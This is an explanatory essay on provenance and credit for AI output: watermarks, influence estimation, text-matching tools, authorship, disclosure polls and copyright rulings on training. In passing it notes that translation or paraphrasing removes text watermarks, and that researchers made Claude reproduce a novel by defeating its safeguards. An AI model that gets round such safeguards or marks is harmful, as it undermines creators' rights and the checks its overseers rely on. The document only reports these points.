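A watermark in text has to lie in the choice of words. In a scheme that University of Maryland researchers published in 2023, a secret key and the previous token determine how to split the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half before each new token. The program then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. Anyone with the key can check a text by counting its green tokens. Someone writing without the key would pick about 100 green tokens in a 200-token text, and 140 or more would occur by chance in fewer than one in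 ten million such texts.

Watermarks are hard to detect in short texts because there are too few tokens to count. If a watermark favors a "green" half of the vocabulary, unmarked text will have at least seven green tokens out of ten about one time in six, but it will almost never have 140 out of 200, which is the same proportion. Translation removes the watermark, and thorough paraphrasing weakens or removes it. Text with little freedom of wording, such as a legal quotation or a line of code, can barely carry one.

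An ordinary user can therefore learn something from finding a credential or watermark, but very little from not finding one. A picture without either may be a person's work, may come from a tool that adds no marks, or may have lost its marks since it was made. Checkers also recognise only the marks they have the keys for.

Even a perfect label does not identify the pictures used to train the generator, though its manifest can list a photo that the café owner uploaded as a starting point. Provenance metadata can still address training, because a creator can attach a signed refusal of AI training to her own picture, but that refusal is as easy to lose as other provenance metadata.

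### What influence means

Attribution is harder because it depends on something that never happened. To know how much a work shaped an output, we need to know what the model would have done without it. The usual definition is:

Influence of a work on an output = score of the output under a model trained on all the data − its score under a model trained without that work

The score is typically the probability that the model gives to the output. For example, a tiny model might complete the phrase "the sea was" by counting the words that follow it in the training data, which contains ten sentences with that phrase from four writers. Ann wrote "hungry" twice, Ben and Cara each wrote "calm" three times, and Dev wrote "cold" twice. The model gives each word a probability equal to its share of the ten sentences, so "calm" gets 0.60 and "hungry" gets 0.20.

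Without Ann's work, the probability of "hungry" falls from 0.20 to zero, so her influence on it is +0.20. Without Ben's work, seven sentences remain, two of them with "hungry". The probability rises to 0.29, so Ben's influence on "hungry" is −0.09. Doing this for everyone gives:

| Writer | Influence on "hungry" | Influence on "calm" |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | +0.20 | −0.15 |
| Ben | −0.09 | +0.17 |
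| Cara | −0.09 | +0.17 |
| Dev | −0.05 | −0.15 |

The figures in the last column can't be used to divide credit by percentages. If both Ben's and Cara's sentences were removed, the model's probability of producing "calm" would be zero. But each gets only 0.17, because the other's sentences make up for the missing ones. The four figures add up to 0.04, far below 0.60.

The Shapley value, a method from economics, averages each writer's effect over every possible combination of the others, and the resulting shares add up to the total effect. Calculating it requires a model for each combination of writers, which means 16 models for four writers and more than a billion for thirty.

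### Estimating influence without retraining

Leaving out a writer means counting again in the toy case, but a real model has to be retrained. Ettinger and colleagues took about 56 days on 1,024 specialised processors to get from the start of training to an evaluation of the larger Olmo 3 model, and put the price at $2.75 million. At that rate, leaving out each book in turn from a collection the size of Books3 would cost about $550 billion and take some 30,000 years if the runs were done one at a time. These figures assume one run per book, but researchers would need several to separate a book's effect from the noise, because training starts from random parameters and two runs on identical data differ a little.

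Retraining a model once for a single dispute is more realistic. A developer could leave out one publisher's archive and see what changed, at least for a model of Olmo's size. Only the developer, or someone else with all the training data, could do this.

Researchers have therefore looked for approximations. The classic one, called an influence function, uses the finished model to estimate how much including a particular work in training changed each parameter. It then multiplies each change by the sensitivity of the output's score to that parameter and adds the results. For example, a novel might raise the first parameter of a two-parameter model by 0.002 and lower the second by 0.001. If the score rises by 10 per unit of the first parameter and by 4 per unit of the second, the novel's estimated influence is 0.002 × 10 − 0.001 × 4 = 0.016.

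Estimating the shifts is the difficult part, because the parameters depend on one another. A full table of those dependencies for a model with 7 billion parameters would have 49 billion billion entries, so researchers use a simplified version. They must also repeat the calculation for each document. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied influence functions to a model with 52 billion parameters, but they scored only a selection of the training text. In 2025 Liu and colleagues judged influence functions effective on a small scale but intractable for trillions of tokens.

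Another way to estimate a work's effect is to train many small models, each on a random half of the data. About half the models will have trained on any given work, so researchers can compare them with the rest, and they can reuse the same models for every work. However, the results apply to small models, and a single work's effect is easily lost among the other differences between the models.

All these estimates are hard to check for the largest models. Checking one means retraining the model without the work and comparing the results, which is the expense the method is supposed to avoid.

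### Tools that match text

OLMoTrace, from the Allen Institute for AI, avoids the problem by looking for something simpler. It shows people which phrases in an Olmo model's reply also occur word for word in the training data. For the largest model in the 2025 version, the data ran to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The software works in five steps:

1. It finds every stretch of the reply that occurs exactly in the training data, ignoring those inside a longer match.
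2. It keeps about one phrase for every twenty tokens of the reply, favouring long phrases made of uncommon words.
3. It fetches up to ten documents containing each phrase, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping phrases and repeated documents.
5. It ranks the documents by how well their vocabulary fits the whole conversation.

The developers sorted the data in advance, rather like a dictionary, so this takes about four and a half seconds for a typical reply. For most web documents, the user can also open the original web address.

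Users can easily mistake OLMoTrace's results for footnotes. A chatbot that searches the web receives the pages before it writes, but OLMoTrace searches only after the reply is complete. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents it finds as causes of the reply or as citations for it. In their example, the model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the tool found pages with the same words. Those pages help a reader check the claim, but the model might have given the same answer if any one of them had been missing.

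Matching also misses sources. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on code whose variables and functions had been renamed, which does not change what the program does. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace was far worse than a rival method at ranking the true source near the top. Each new name broke the match into short fragments found in many files.

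In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, the model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien. OLMoTrace highlighted the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" and displayed a matching piece of fan fiction about hobbits. A user who credited that document would credit the fan but not Tolkien.

### A living artist's style

Suppose the café owner asked for a harbour scene in the style of a living painter, and the resulting picture copied none of her paintings. A signed label on the poster would identify the tool. The painter could check whether her work was used if the developer published its list of training images, but most commercial developers don't. A search for similar images might find her paintings, or it might equally find an imitator's, as with the hobbit story.

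If anyone could measure influence, the result would depend on what counted as "a work". If one of the painter's pictures were removed from the training data, the others would still teach the model her style, so each picture scores close to zero, for the same reason that Ben and Cara scored so low. Removing all of them could have a large effect. Similarly, if Ben and Cara were pen names of one writer, that writer's influence on "calm" would be the full 0.60. The painter therefore has a much stronger claim to credit for her whole body of work than for any one picture. But even without her pictures, the model could still learn some of her style from imitators, and the boats and water probably come more from thousands of photographs than from her work.

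In this case the best evidence is the prompt, where the owner typed the painter's name, so the owner knows whom to credit without any technology. Attribution is harder when the prompt names no artist but the output still resembles a particular artist's style.

### A phrase that thousands of people wrote

If a reply contains "at the end of the day", OLMoTrace would probably filter the phrase out as too ordinary. If it kept the phrase, it would show ten documents chosen at random from the thousands that contain it, and crediting those ten writers would be arbitrary. The model learned the phrase entirely from such documents, but each one's influence would be practically zero. No particular writer has a claim to credit, so leaving it out wrongs no one.

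Some phrases are common because many people quote one person. Wayne Gretzky's line about missing every shot you don't take is all over the web, often without his name. A matching tool could return ten posters and mugs, and each would again have had close to zero influence on the model's output. A dictionary of quotations would be a better way to find the source, because who said something first doesn't depend on how the model was trained.

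### What "credit the sources" can mean

Asking users of generative tools to credit their sources can mean several things, some of which are possible now. A user can name the tool and say what it did. If the tool searched the web, the user can open the pages it found and cite the ones that support the claim. A user who asked for a particular person's style can name that person. If a long, distinctive passage matches a published book, the user can credit the author without knowing which of the many online copies the model learned it from.

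Developers can credit people collectively by publishing what they trained on. Olmo's developers have done this in full, and the EU form asks for a less detailed version. Creators may not regard such a list as credit, since one name among millions does not lead readers to their work.

Nobody can give a complete list of the people whose work shaped a particular paragraph or picture, with a fair share for each. Asking the chatbot for one produces only a plausible-looking list, as with counter-prompting. Better approximations may one day identify the works or groups of works that mattered most to an output. They would still have to deal with Ben and Cara, and somebody would first have to decide whether to count by painting, painter or school of painting.

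## Authorship of work made with AI

Crediting someone acknowledges a contribution, while calling someone the author means that this person made the work and answers for it. Legal authorship is narrower and determines who holds the copyright. It can differ from authorship in the everyday sense. Under American law, an employer counts as the author of a logo that its illustrator drew at work. A politician can deliver a speech as her own when an aide wrote every line.

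With generative tools, it is often unclear who did the making. Consider three people:

- The café owner types "fishing harbour at dusk, watercolour" and prints the first picture that appears.
- A woman asks a chatbot to draft her father's obituary, then corrects the facts, cuts half of it and rewrites most of the rest.
- An artist generates a dozen portraits of people who never existed, prints them on cotton, cuts them up, and sews and paints the pieces into a wall hanging.

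### What makes someone an author

Lawyers, philosophers and journal editors have required four things of an author, in varying combinations: originality, control over expression, intention and responsibility.

In American law, a work is original if it comes from the author and shows at least a little creativity. Hard work is not enough, and in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) the Supreme Court refused copyright in the white pages of a telephone directory despite the labour of compiling the listings. The artist's hanging is plainly original, and so are the sentences the daughter wrote. The harbour picture may not resemble any existing painting, but whatever is new in it did not come from the café owner.

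Control matters because copyright protects the way a person expresses an idea, not the idea itself. A harbour at dusk in watercolour is an idea, and the generator determined its expression, including the number of boats and the fall of the light. If the owner runs the prompt again, the generator will start from different random noise and produce a different harbour. The daughter controlled most of the obituary, but she kept a few of the chatbot's sentences because she liked them, and it is debatable whether that makes them hers. The artist did not choose the faces' features, though she chose everything that happened to them afterwards, so she may be the author of the hanging but not of the portraits in it.

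The café owner can meet the requirement of intention more easily. The philosopher Paisley Livingston, in *Art and Intention* (2005), defines an author roughly as someone who deliberately does something to express or communicate. The owner put up the poster to tell passers-by that the café is by the sea, which seems to qualify. But if a customer asks why one boat has no mast, the owner can only say that it came out that way. This doesn't necessarily rule out authorship, since Jackson Pollock did not plan every drip either. But Pollock threw the paint himself and could judge each throw before the next, while the owner saw nothing until the picture was finished.

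Responsibility means answering for the work. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) explains that medical journals expect an author to have contributed substantially, drafted or critically revised the text, approved the final version and accepted responsibility for all of it. The paper adds that *Nature* and others discourage or prohibit naming a text generator as an author. A program cannot answer for an error, but all three people in the examples can. If the obituary gives the wrong wedding date, the aunts will ring the daughter, even if a program wrote it. Responsibility alone is too weak a test of authorship, though, because a newspaper publisher also answers for articles that other people wrote.

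Authorship is therefore hard to settle for an image made only by prompting, because the owner is responsible for it and arguably intended it, but controlled very little of it. Whether people call the owner its author depends on whether they think of authorship mainly as taking responsibility for a work or as making it.

### The law in the United States

The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025) that people who use AI keep the copyright in what they contribute themselves. This covers their own text or drawings that remain perceptible in the output, a creative selection or arrangement of generated material, and creative changes to that material. The Office concluded that prompts alone, with the tools then generally available, do not give users enough control to make them authors of the output, though it said future tools might.

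The Office had already made this distinction in 2023, when it accepted the copyright in the text and arrangement of *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book by Kris Kashtanova, but not in the individual pictures, which the image generator Midjourney produced. By the same reasoning, the artist could register her wall hanging but not the printed faces, and the daughter could register her own sentences. The café owner would have no copyright in the harbour picture, so a rival café could use it on its own poster.

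Two court cases have tested the rule. In the first, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture with his AI system named as its only author. A federal appeals court ruled against him in March 2025, holding that a work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being". The case ended on 2 March 2026, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). That refusal left the ruling in place without endorsing its reasons. Thaler had told the Office that no human made the picture, and the appeals court declined to consider his later argument that he was the author himself, so the case decided little about people who do part of the work.

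*Allen v. Perlmutter* is about Jason Allen's attempt to register the copyright in *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an image he made with Midjourney, altered in Photoshop and enlarged with other software. It won the digital art competition at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. The U.S. Copyright Office was willing to register his alterations if he excluded the underlying Midjourney image from his claim. He declined, the Office refused registration, and he sued.

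According to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*, Allen argues that more than 600 prompts amount to creative work and that Midjourney is a tool like a camera. He relies on an 1884 case in which the Supreme Court upheld the copyright in Napoleon Sarony's photograph of Oscar Wilde. Sarony had posed Wilde and arranged the costume, the draperies and the light, so the case fits the Office's emphasis on control fairly well. An ordinary phone snapshot would be a better example for Allen, because the person taking it may arrange nothing and press one button, yet few people doubt that it has an author.

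The U.S. Copyright Office replied in *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (January 2026). It argues that Allen supplied ideas and then chose among the results, and that neither made him the author of the image, however much effort he put in. It also rejects the claim that approving expression he had not authored allowed him to adopt it. This reasoning would count against the daughter's claim to the chatbot sentences she kept.

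Allen differs from someone taking a snapshot mostly in foresight. A person with a phone sees the picture on the screen before pressing the button, while Allen saw each image only after the generator had made it. He could reject it and try again, which is a real creative judgement, but more like an art director's than a photographer's. An art director does not usually count as an author of the illustrations they commission, even after forty revisions. This seems to me the weaker side of Allen's case, though it would be stronger with a tool that let him move a figure or change a lamp without altering anything else.

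In July 2026 Allen was still asking the court to overturn the refusal, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026). The Office argues that the court should consider only whether the refusal was reasonable on the record, and that Allen would lose anyway because he would not limit his claim. If the judge accepts the second argument, the ruling could leave open whether prompting counts as authorship. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that neither the Office nor the courts have drawn a clear line for how much human contribution is enough.

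### A different answer in Beijing

In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled for a man who had generated pictures with Stable Diffusion and posted them online. Another user had removed the watermark from one of the pictures and used it in an article. The court treated the model as a tool and found that the man was the author because he had used enough of his own judgement in choosing prompts and settings and making adjustments. It ordered an apology and 500 yuan in damages.

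The Beijing judges and the Copyright Office both required a human author and some originality, but they differed over whether choosing and refining instructions counts as shaping the picture. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles (2025) point out in *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* that not all Chinese courts agree with the Beijing judges. Even under the Beijing approach, the café owner might lose because they typed five words and accepted the first result.

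### Who signs

Draxler and colleagues studied how people credit authorship when nobody has given them a rule. In July 2022 they asked 30 people to produce four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York and upload them to a website. Participants wrote one postcard themselves. For the other three, they edited up to 30 words of a text by the language model GPT-3, chose one of three GPT-3 texts, or were given one. Each time, they filled in an empty "author" box.

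Participants mostly said that the three GPT-3 postcards should belong to the AI, on a scale from "me" to "AI". But for each of these postcards, only six or seven of the 30 participants mentioned AI in the author box, and most of the rest gave their own names. Draxler and colleagues call this the AI Ghostwriter Effect. Participants who felt more in control of the text also felt more ownership of it, but whether they edited the text, chose it or just received it made no reliable difference to their sense of ownership.

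The second study, in December 2022, involved 96 people. Each received two postcards, one supposedly by an AI and the other by a human ghostwriter called Sasha. GPT-3 had written both. This time participants picked the author from a menu that included AI, GPT-3, Sasha and their own name. Of the 96, 71 credited the AI and 79 credited Sasha or another human. The paper describes the gap as large, but it is eight people, and the reported significance test gives a value too high for those counts.

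The bigger difference is between the two studies, with under a quarter of participants crediting AI in the first and about three-quarters in the second. The studies differed in other ways too, so the menu may not explain all of the increase, but the result suggests that many people who leave AI out are not determined to hide it. They may not have thought of a program as something that belongs in an author box. Several participants described AI as a tool, and one compared it to Word or Google Docs. Others did want to hide their use of AI, including one who feared that people "would feel offended" to learn that the writer couldn't be bothered.

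A postcard is also an unusual text for studying authorship. In his 1969 lecture "What Is an Author?", Michel Foucault said that a private letter has a signer but no author. He thought of authorship as a role that a society gives to some texts and not to others. That helps explain why people forgive a ghostwritten speech but punish a ghostwritten exam essay. An exam is meant to find out what the student can do, so by signing it the student claims to have done the work. The study's participants had not been to New York, and nobody they knew would read the postcards, so the results are probably weak evidence about exams or novels.

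### The poll about hiding it

In July 2026 several outlets reported that half of adults would publish work made mainly by AI without saying so. The poll came from Use.AI, a company that sells access to AI models and so gains if people see AI use as normal. It surveyed 7,200 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, the rest of Europe and Latin America. TechRadar's *Half of adults admit they would publish work created mainly by AI* rounds 46 per cent up to half. According to The Next Web's *Nearly half of adults would hide AI use in their work*, the press release did not say how the company found respondents or give a margin of error. Without a known sampling method, the large sample does little to make the result more reliable.

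Both outlets presented the results as a double standard, because 54 per cent of respondents said that other people should disclose their use of AI. But the 46 per cent who would not disclose their own use could be exactly the people who don't think others need to, in which case nobody is being inconsistent. Some respondents probably would hide their own use while expecting others to disclose theirs, but their number can't be worked out from the published totals.

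Many respondents may also have been guessing about their own behaviour. In YouGov's 2026 American poll *Who uses AI to write?*, 51 per cent said they never use AI to write, down from 60 per cent a year earlier.

According to Use.AI's figures, 69 per cent said that work was theirs if they had given the instructions and approved the result, 74 per cent if they had revised it, and 71 per cent if they had taken responsibility for its accuracy. If these figures are roughly right, many people would call the café owner the author of the harbour, and revising the work adds little to the claim. Most people would then not make the Copyright Office's distinction between prompting and revising.

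People who don't disclose their use of AI may be right to expect a bad reaction. In *From political speeches to songs*, Kennedy (2025) reports that the Pew Research Center asked Americans how they would feel on learning that AI was involved in seven scenarios. Responses leaned negative in all seven, although many people had no strong feeling. According to FIU News' *Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they've collaborated with AI*, researchers tested reactions to a composer's work with and without a mention of AI and concluded that creators' fears about disclosure may be justified. A general duty to disclose therefore puts honest people at a disadvantage unless most others comply too.

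It is also hard to say what a duty to declare AI use would cover. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* reports that 0.1 per cent of academic papers declare AI use. One reader replied that they had long dictated with voice-recognition software because of a disability, and that this was a form of AI but did not belong in the same category as ChatGPT. Stating what the tool did, such as "a chatbot wrote the first draft", would avoid this problem better than ticking a box marked "AI used".

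### Whom the public would call the author

Lima and colleagues ran an online art competition in which people had something to gain from their answers. They recruited Americans through a website for paid studies and kept 432. Ninety-five participants made an image with DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator, and judged their own work. Another 169 made an image and then judged four by other people, and 168 only judged. The ten best images won $25 each and a place in an online gallery.

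Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that each of four parties was an author of the image, and ticked everyone they thought should have rights over it. In the first column, 0 is neutral and 3 is strong agreement.

| Party | Average rating as an author | Share giving it commercial rights |
|---|---|---|
| Artists whose work trained the model | 0.58 | About 50% |
| Person who used the model | 0.51 | Over 60% |
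| The AI model | 0.03 | About 19% |
| Company that developed the model | −0.48 | About 33% |

Opinions varied widely around these mild averages. Still, people rated the artists as highly as the users, which is very different from American law. They also distinguished authorship from rights, ranking the company last as an author but ahead of the model for commercial rights.

Lima and colleagues expected participants to favour themselves. Creators did score the quality of their own images nearly two points out of ten higher than people who were only judging, but they rated themselves 0.85 of a point lower as authors than rival competitors rated them. Lima and colleagues suggest that creators may have been thinking of the liability that comes with authorship. Another possibility is that creators knew how little they had done because they had just watched DALL-E 3 turn a sentence into a picture,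 though the rivals had watched it too.

Self-interest may have reappeared over money. Creators had about half the odds of giving the training artists commercial copying rights as the people who only judged, although the result only just reached statistical significance. This narrow finding is what a sceptic would predict, because creators lose money by sharing the income but not by calling the artists authors.

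An earlier survey seems to contradict the artists' high rating. Guo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Copyleft for Alleviating AIGC Copyright Dilemma*, asked 250 people who should own the copyright in an AI-generated *Mona Lisa* in the style of Van Gogh, and 211 gave valid answers. The options were Van Gogh, Leonardo da Vinci, the person using the model, the model's owner, and the owner of the training data, who came last. Guo and colleagues suggest that people find data hard to copyright and give more weight to the algorithm than the data.

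The survey did not test that explanation, and the answers suggest a different one. The other four options drew similar numbers, so a large share of respondents chose Leonardo or Van Gogh, who cannot own anything but whose paintings are the obvious training data for that picture. Respondents may have taken "data owner" to mean a company that stores data. Lima and colleagues first told participants that such models learn from human-made pictures, then asked about "the artists whose creations were used", and the artists did well. Public views of training data seem to depend heavily on whether the question mentions a person.

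### Are the makers of training data authors?

The argument that the painters whose pictures trained the model authored its output starts from the Copyright Office's emphasis on control. If the café owner did not decide how the boats look, we can ask which person did. The developers adjusted the model's parameters with no particular harbour in mind. Of the people involved, only the painters had worked out how to paint a wet hull in watercolour. The argument is correct in cases of memorisation. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced most of *Frankenstein*, Mary Shelley was the author of the result, whoever typed the prompt.

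For ordinary outputs, the argument goes too far. Those painters made decisions only about their own pictures. American law recognises joint authors only if they intended to merge their contributions into a single work, and these people did not know that the work would exist. Authors are also responsible for what they make. If ten thousand illustrators share authorship of the harbour poster, they also share authorship of the next fake photograph of a politician, and I doubt that many of them want that responsibility.

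Painters whose work was used to train an image model can be called contributors, since a contributor need not have intended the final result or answer for it. Scientific journals already separate contribution from authorship. The CRediT taxonomy, a standard list of research roles, lets a paper record who supplied materials or wrote the software, whether or not those people qualify as authors. Since one painter's effect on one generated poster is usually close to zero, painters are better described as contributors to the model than to any single output.

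The word "contributor" is awkward, however, because it implies a choice to contribute. A photographer whose pictures a crawler copied without asking may reasonably object that she made no such choice. "Source" is more accurate, though less flattering to everyone.

The case for "neither" rests on how people learn. A watercolourist who taught herself by copying Turner does not list him as a contributor to her paintings, and nobody thinks she should, because painters learn technique from one another and none of them owns it. If a model has mostly learned general patterns, its relation to the artists whose work it was trained on looks similar.

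The comparison is weaker than it seems. We leave Turner out because the watercolourist made the choices in her picture. Nobody made such choices for the café owner's harbour. The comparison fits the wall hanging much better, because the artist's own cutting and sewing account for most of what we see. So the less the user does, the harder it is to dismiss the people whose work trained the model, although this still does not make them authors.

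People often decide who should own AI-made work by weighing the consequences. Guo and colleagues argue that giving copyright to data owners would mean tracing millions of people and would invite mass lawsuits. They say that giving it to developers would put off users, who do not want to pay to create somebody else's property, and that giving it to users could overwhelm the registration system. They propose "copyleft", a licence from the free-software movement that lets anyone use a work provided that whatever they make from it carries the same terms. This could reduce disputes over outputs, but it would not pay the painters.

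It seems best to describe most creators of training data as contributors to the model, and to call them authors only when an output reproduces their work. Even when they are not authors, they can object to the use of their work without permission.

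## What copyright law settles about training and what it leaves open

Creators who object to AI companies training on their work have mostly sued over copyright. Authors, news outlets, music labels and others have filed dozens of these lawsuits against technology companies, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Copyright law addresses some of their complaints much better than others, because it controls copying but does not decide who deserves credit for a new technology or a share of its profits.

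### What copyright protects

Copyright lets the owner of a work control who copies, distributes or adapts it, for a limited time. It protects the way a work expresses an idea, but not ideas, facts or methods themselves.

Copyright does not protect style either. If the café owner's generator produces a harbour scene in a living painter's style without copying any of her pictures, the painter has no copyright claim over the poster, even if the imitation is obvious.

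An output can copy expression without repeating whole sentences, because a detailed plot or a distinctive character can count as expression. In October 2025 Sidney Stein, a federal judge in New York, let authors pursue a claim that ChatGPT's outputs, including a summary of *A Game of Thrones*, were too close to their books, but he did not decide whether they were.

Unlike a person, a computer can't read a novel without copying it, so training raises a copyright question even if no user ever sees a line of the book. The *Order on Fair Use* (2025) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California describes four kinds of copy that Anthropic made of each book it selected for training: a working copy, a cleaned copy, a copy converted into tokens and, as the plaintiffs argued, a compressed copy inside the finished model.

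The right to be named as a work's author is separate from ownership of its copyright. The Berne Convention, a treaty with more than 180 members, requires countries to let authors claim authorship even after they have sold the copyright. The United States grants this right explicitly only for some visual art, such as paintings and signed limited editions, so an American novelist can't use it. In Britain authors must assert the right, so many British books state that the author has done so. Even in countries where the right is strong, it generally applies only when somebody publishes or exhibits the author's work, so it generally doesn't entitle her to be named on an AI output that reproduces none of that work.

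Some creators ask for credit through a licence, as many photographers do when they share pictures under Creative Commons terms. But a licence's conditions bind only people who need the licence. If the law already allows a developer to copy the pictures for training, the developer can ignore the request for credit.

Whether training is lawful is also a separate question from whether it is fair to creators. Anthropic bought many of its printed books second-hand, and authors earn no royalty on a second-hand sale. A judge found that scanning those books was lawful, but an author could reasonably feel that the company had treated her no better than if it had taken her book for free. Conversely, a company that copied a poem without permission might be breaking the law even if the poet would gladly have agreed.

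### Two judges in California

American law has no rule specifically for AI training. Companies rely on fair use, a general defence that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on the market for it.

In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco applied this test to language models and reached similar results for different reasons. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup considered three kinds of copying separately:

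- Training on the books was fair use. Alsup thought the purpose was so different from that of the books that it outweighed the copying of entire works.
- Scanning purchased books was fair use, because each digital copy replaced a printed one that Anthropic destroyed, and there was no evidence that any left the company.
- Downloading more than seven million pirated copies to build a permanent library was not fair use. Anthropic kept the files even after deciding not to train on them.

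The authors argued that Claude would flood the market with competing books. Alsup replied that teaching schoolchildren to write well would also produce competing books, and that copyright does not protect authors from that kind of competition.

Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, the suit that Richard Kadrey and twelve other authors had brought over Llama. He nevertheless wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. He thought the comparison with schoolchildren was poor because one person with a language model can produce countless books in very little time. He reasoned that if those books dilute the market for books written by people, the fourth factor could defeat fair use. The plaintiffs lost because they had presented no real evidence of such harm.

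Chhabria's point about scale is persuasive, but his theory would be hard for an individual author to use. A generated romance can take sales from a novelist without copying any of her expression. And since leaving one book out of the training data usually changes a model very little, she would struggle to show that copying her book caused her lost sales.

The two judges also differed on piracy. Alsup treated the pirated library as a separate use and doubted that any company could justify downloading stolen copies of books it could have bought. Chhabria treated Meta's downloads as a step towards training, so the piracy did not by itself rule out fair use.

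Both judges rejected the argument that authors had lost licence fees for training. If training is fair use, nobody owes a fee for it, so a court can't count the missing fee as harm without assuming that training is unlawful.

Alsup's ruling also depended on the authors not claiming that Claude had given users infringing copies. He wrote that such a claim would make it a different case. He accepted for the sake of argument that the models had memorised books, but relied on the filters between the model and the public. Another court could hear stronger evidence, since Ahmed and colleagues later got Claude to reproduce most of a Harry Potter novel, though only by defeating its safeguards.

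EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes that each ruling depended on the evidence in its own case. A month earlier, the U.S. Copyright Office had concluded that some training would qualify as fair use and some would not.

### What Anthropic paid for

After Alsup's ruling, Anthropic faced a trial over the pirated library. American courts can award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For half a million books, the maximum would have been about $75 billion, and Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion.

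The settlement covered 482,460 books from two pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and required Anthropic to destroy the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge's Approval* (2025). That is far fewer than seven million, partly because the collections held many duplicates and partly because only books with a timely American copyright registration qualified for payment.

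The payment came to about $3,100 for each listed book before legal fees. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports claims for 440,490 books and says the whole fund, less fees and expenses, goes to claimants. That raises the average to about $3,400 per claimed book before fees. Authors often have to share this payment with their publishers.

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors on 20 July 2026. The legal claim was about downloading and keeping pirated books, not training on them. Pirated books could therefore qualify for payment whether or not Anthropic had trained on them, and purchased books could not. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reported that Anthropic would pay authors after using pirated copies to train Claude, which a reader could easily take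 to mean that it was paying for the training.

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors does not cover future works, as The Indiana Lawyer's *Judge approves $1.5B copyright settlement between AI company Anthropic and authors* points out. Authors can also still sue over Claude's outputs, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026*.

### The first appeal ruling

On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit became the first American appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training. The case concerned ROSS Intelligence, which offered lawyers an AI search engine. ROSS's contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos using thousands of "headnotes", summaries of points of law written by editors at Westlaw, a rival service owned by Thomson Reuters. The trial judge had found that the memos copied 2,243 headnotes so closely that no reasonable jury could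 disagree.

Writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the case "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use of them was not fair, because ROSS had used them for a very similar purpose and hoped to compete directly with Westlaw.

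The ruling binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, but not those in California or New York. It concerns a search engine that returned passages from court opinions and generated no new text. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed this, but that copyright lawyers expect the reasoning to be tested almost immediately in other AI cases.

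Interest groups disagree about the decision in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) was written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (Authors Alliance, 2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use.

The case should worry chatbot companies because ROSS lost even though its users saw only court opinions, which nobody owns, and never the headnotes. Keeping copyrighted text out of a product's outputs may therefore not protect a company if the product does the same job as the material it was trained on. A chatbot that answers questions from newspaper articles looks more like ROSS in this respect than one that helps people write emails.

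The trial judge had also counted harm to a potential market for AI training data, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explained. Both California judges rejected this argument. It matters a great deal to authors because it would make every unpaid licence evidence against the developer.

### Opting out in the European Union

The EU's 2019 copyright directive allows anyone to copy works for text and data mining, which means using software to find patterns in large collections. The person must have lawful access to the work, and the owner must not have reserved the right. For works online, the reservation should be machine-readable. Owners cannot opt out of a separate exception for scientific research by universities, museums and similar bodies.

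The opt-out rule puts the burden on creators. An illustrator must know that the rule exists and object in a form that software can recognise. In Germany, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, the non-profit group behind LAION-5B, over a picture from an agency whose website prohibited automated copying in ordinary English. In 2024 a Hamburg court suggested that this wording might be enough. In December 2025 the appeal court decided that it was not enough for copying done in 2021. An opt-out also does nothing about training that has already happened.

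In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court limited the scope of the text and data mining exception. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had shown that ChatGPT would reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple prompts. The judges accepted that the exception can cover copying to analyse works. But they found that the lyrics were fixed in the model's parameters, and that this counted as a copy the exception did not cover. They held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the outputs. The decision is open to appeal and doesn't bind courts in other EU countries.

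### No decision in Britain

A week before the Munich decision, the High Court in London ruled on a case that the picture agency Getty Images had brought against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. The ruling therefore left open whether training without a licence is lawful there, which many people had expected the case to settle.

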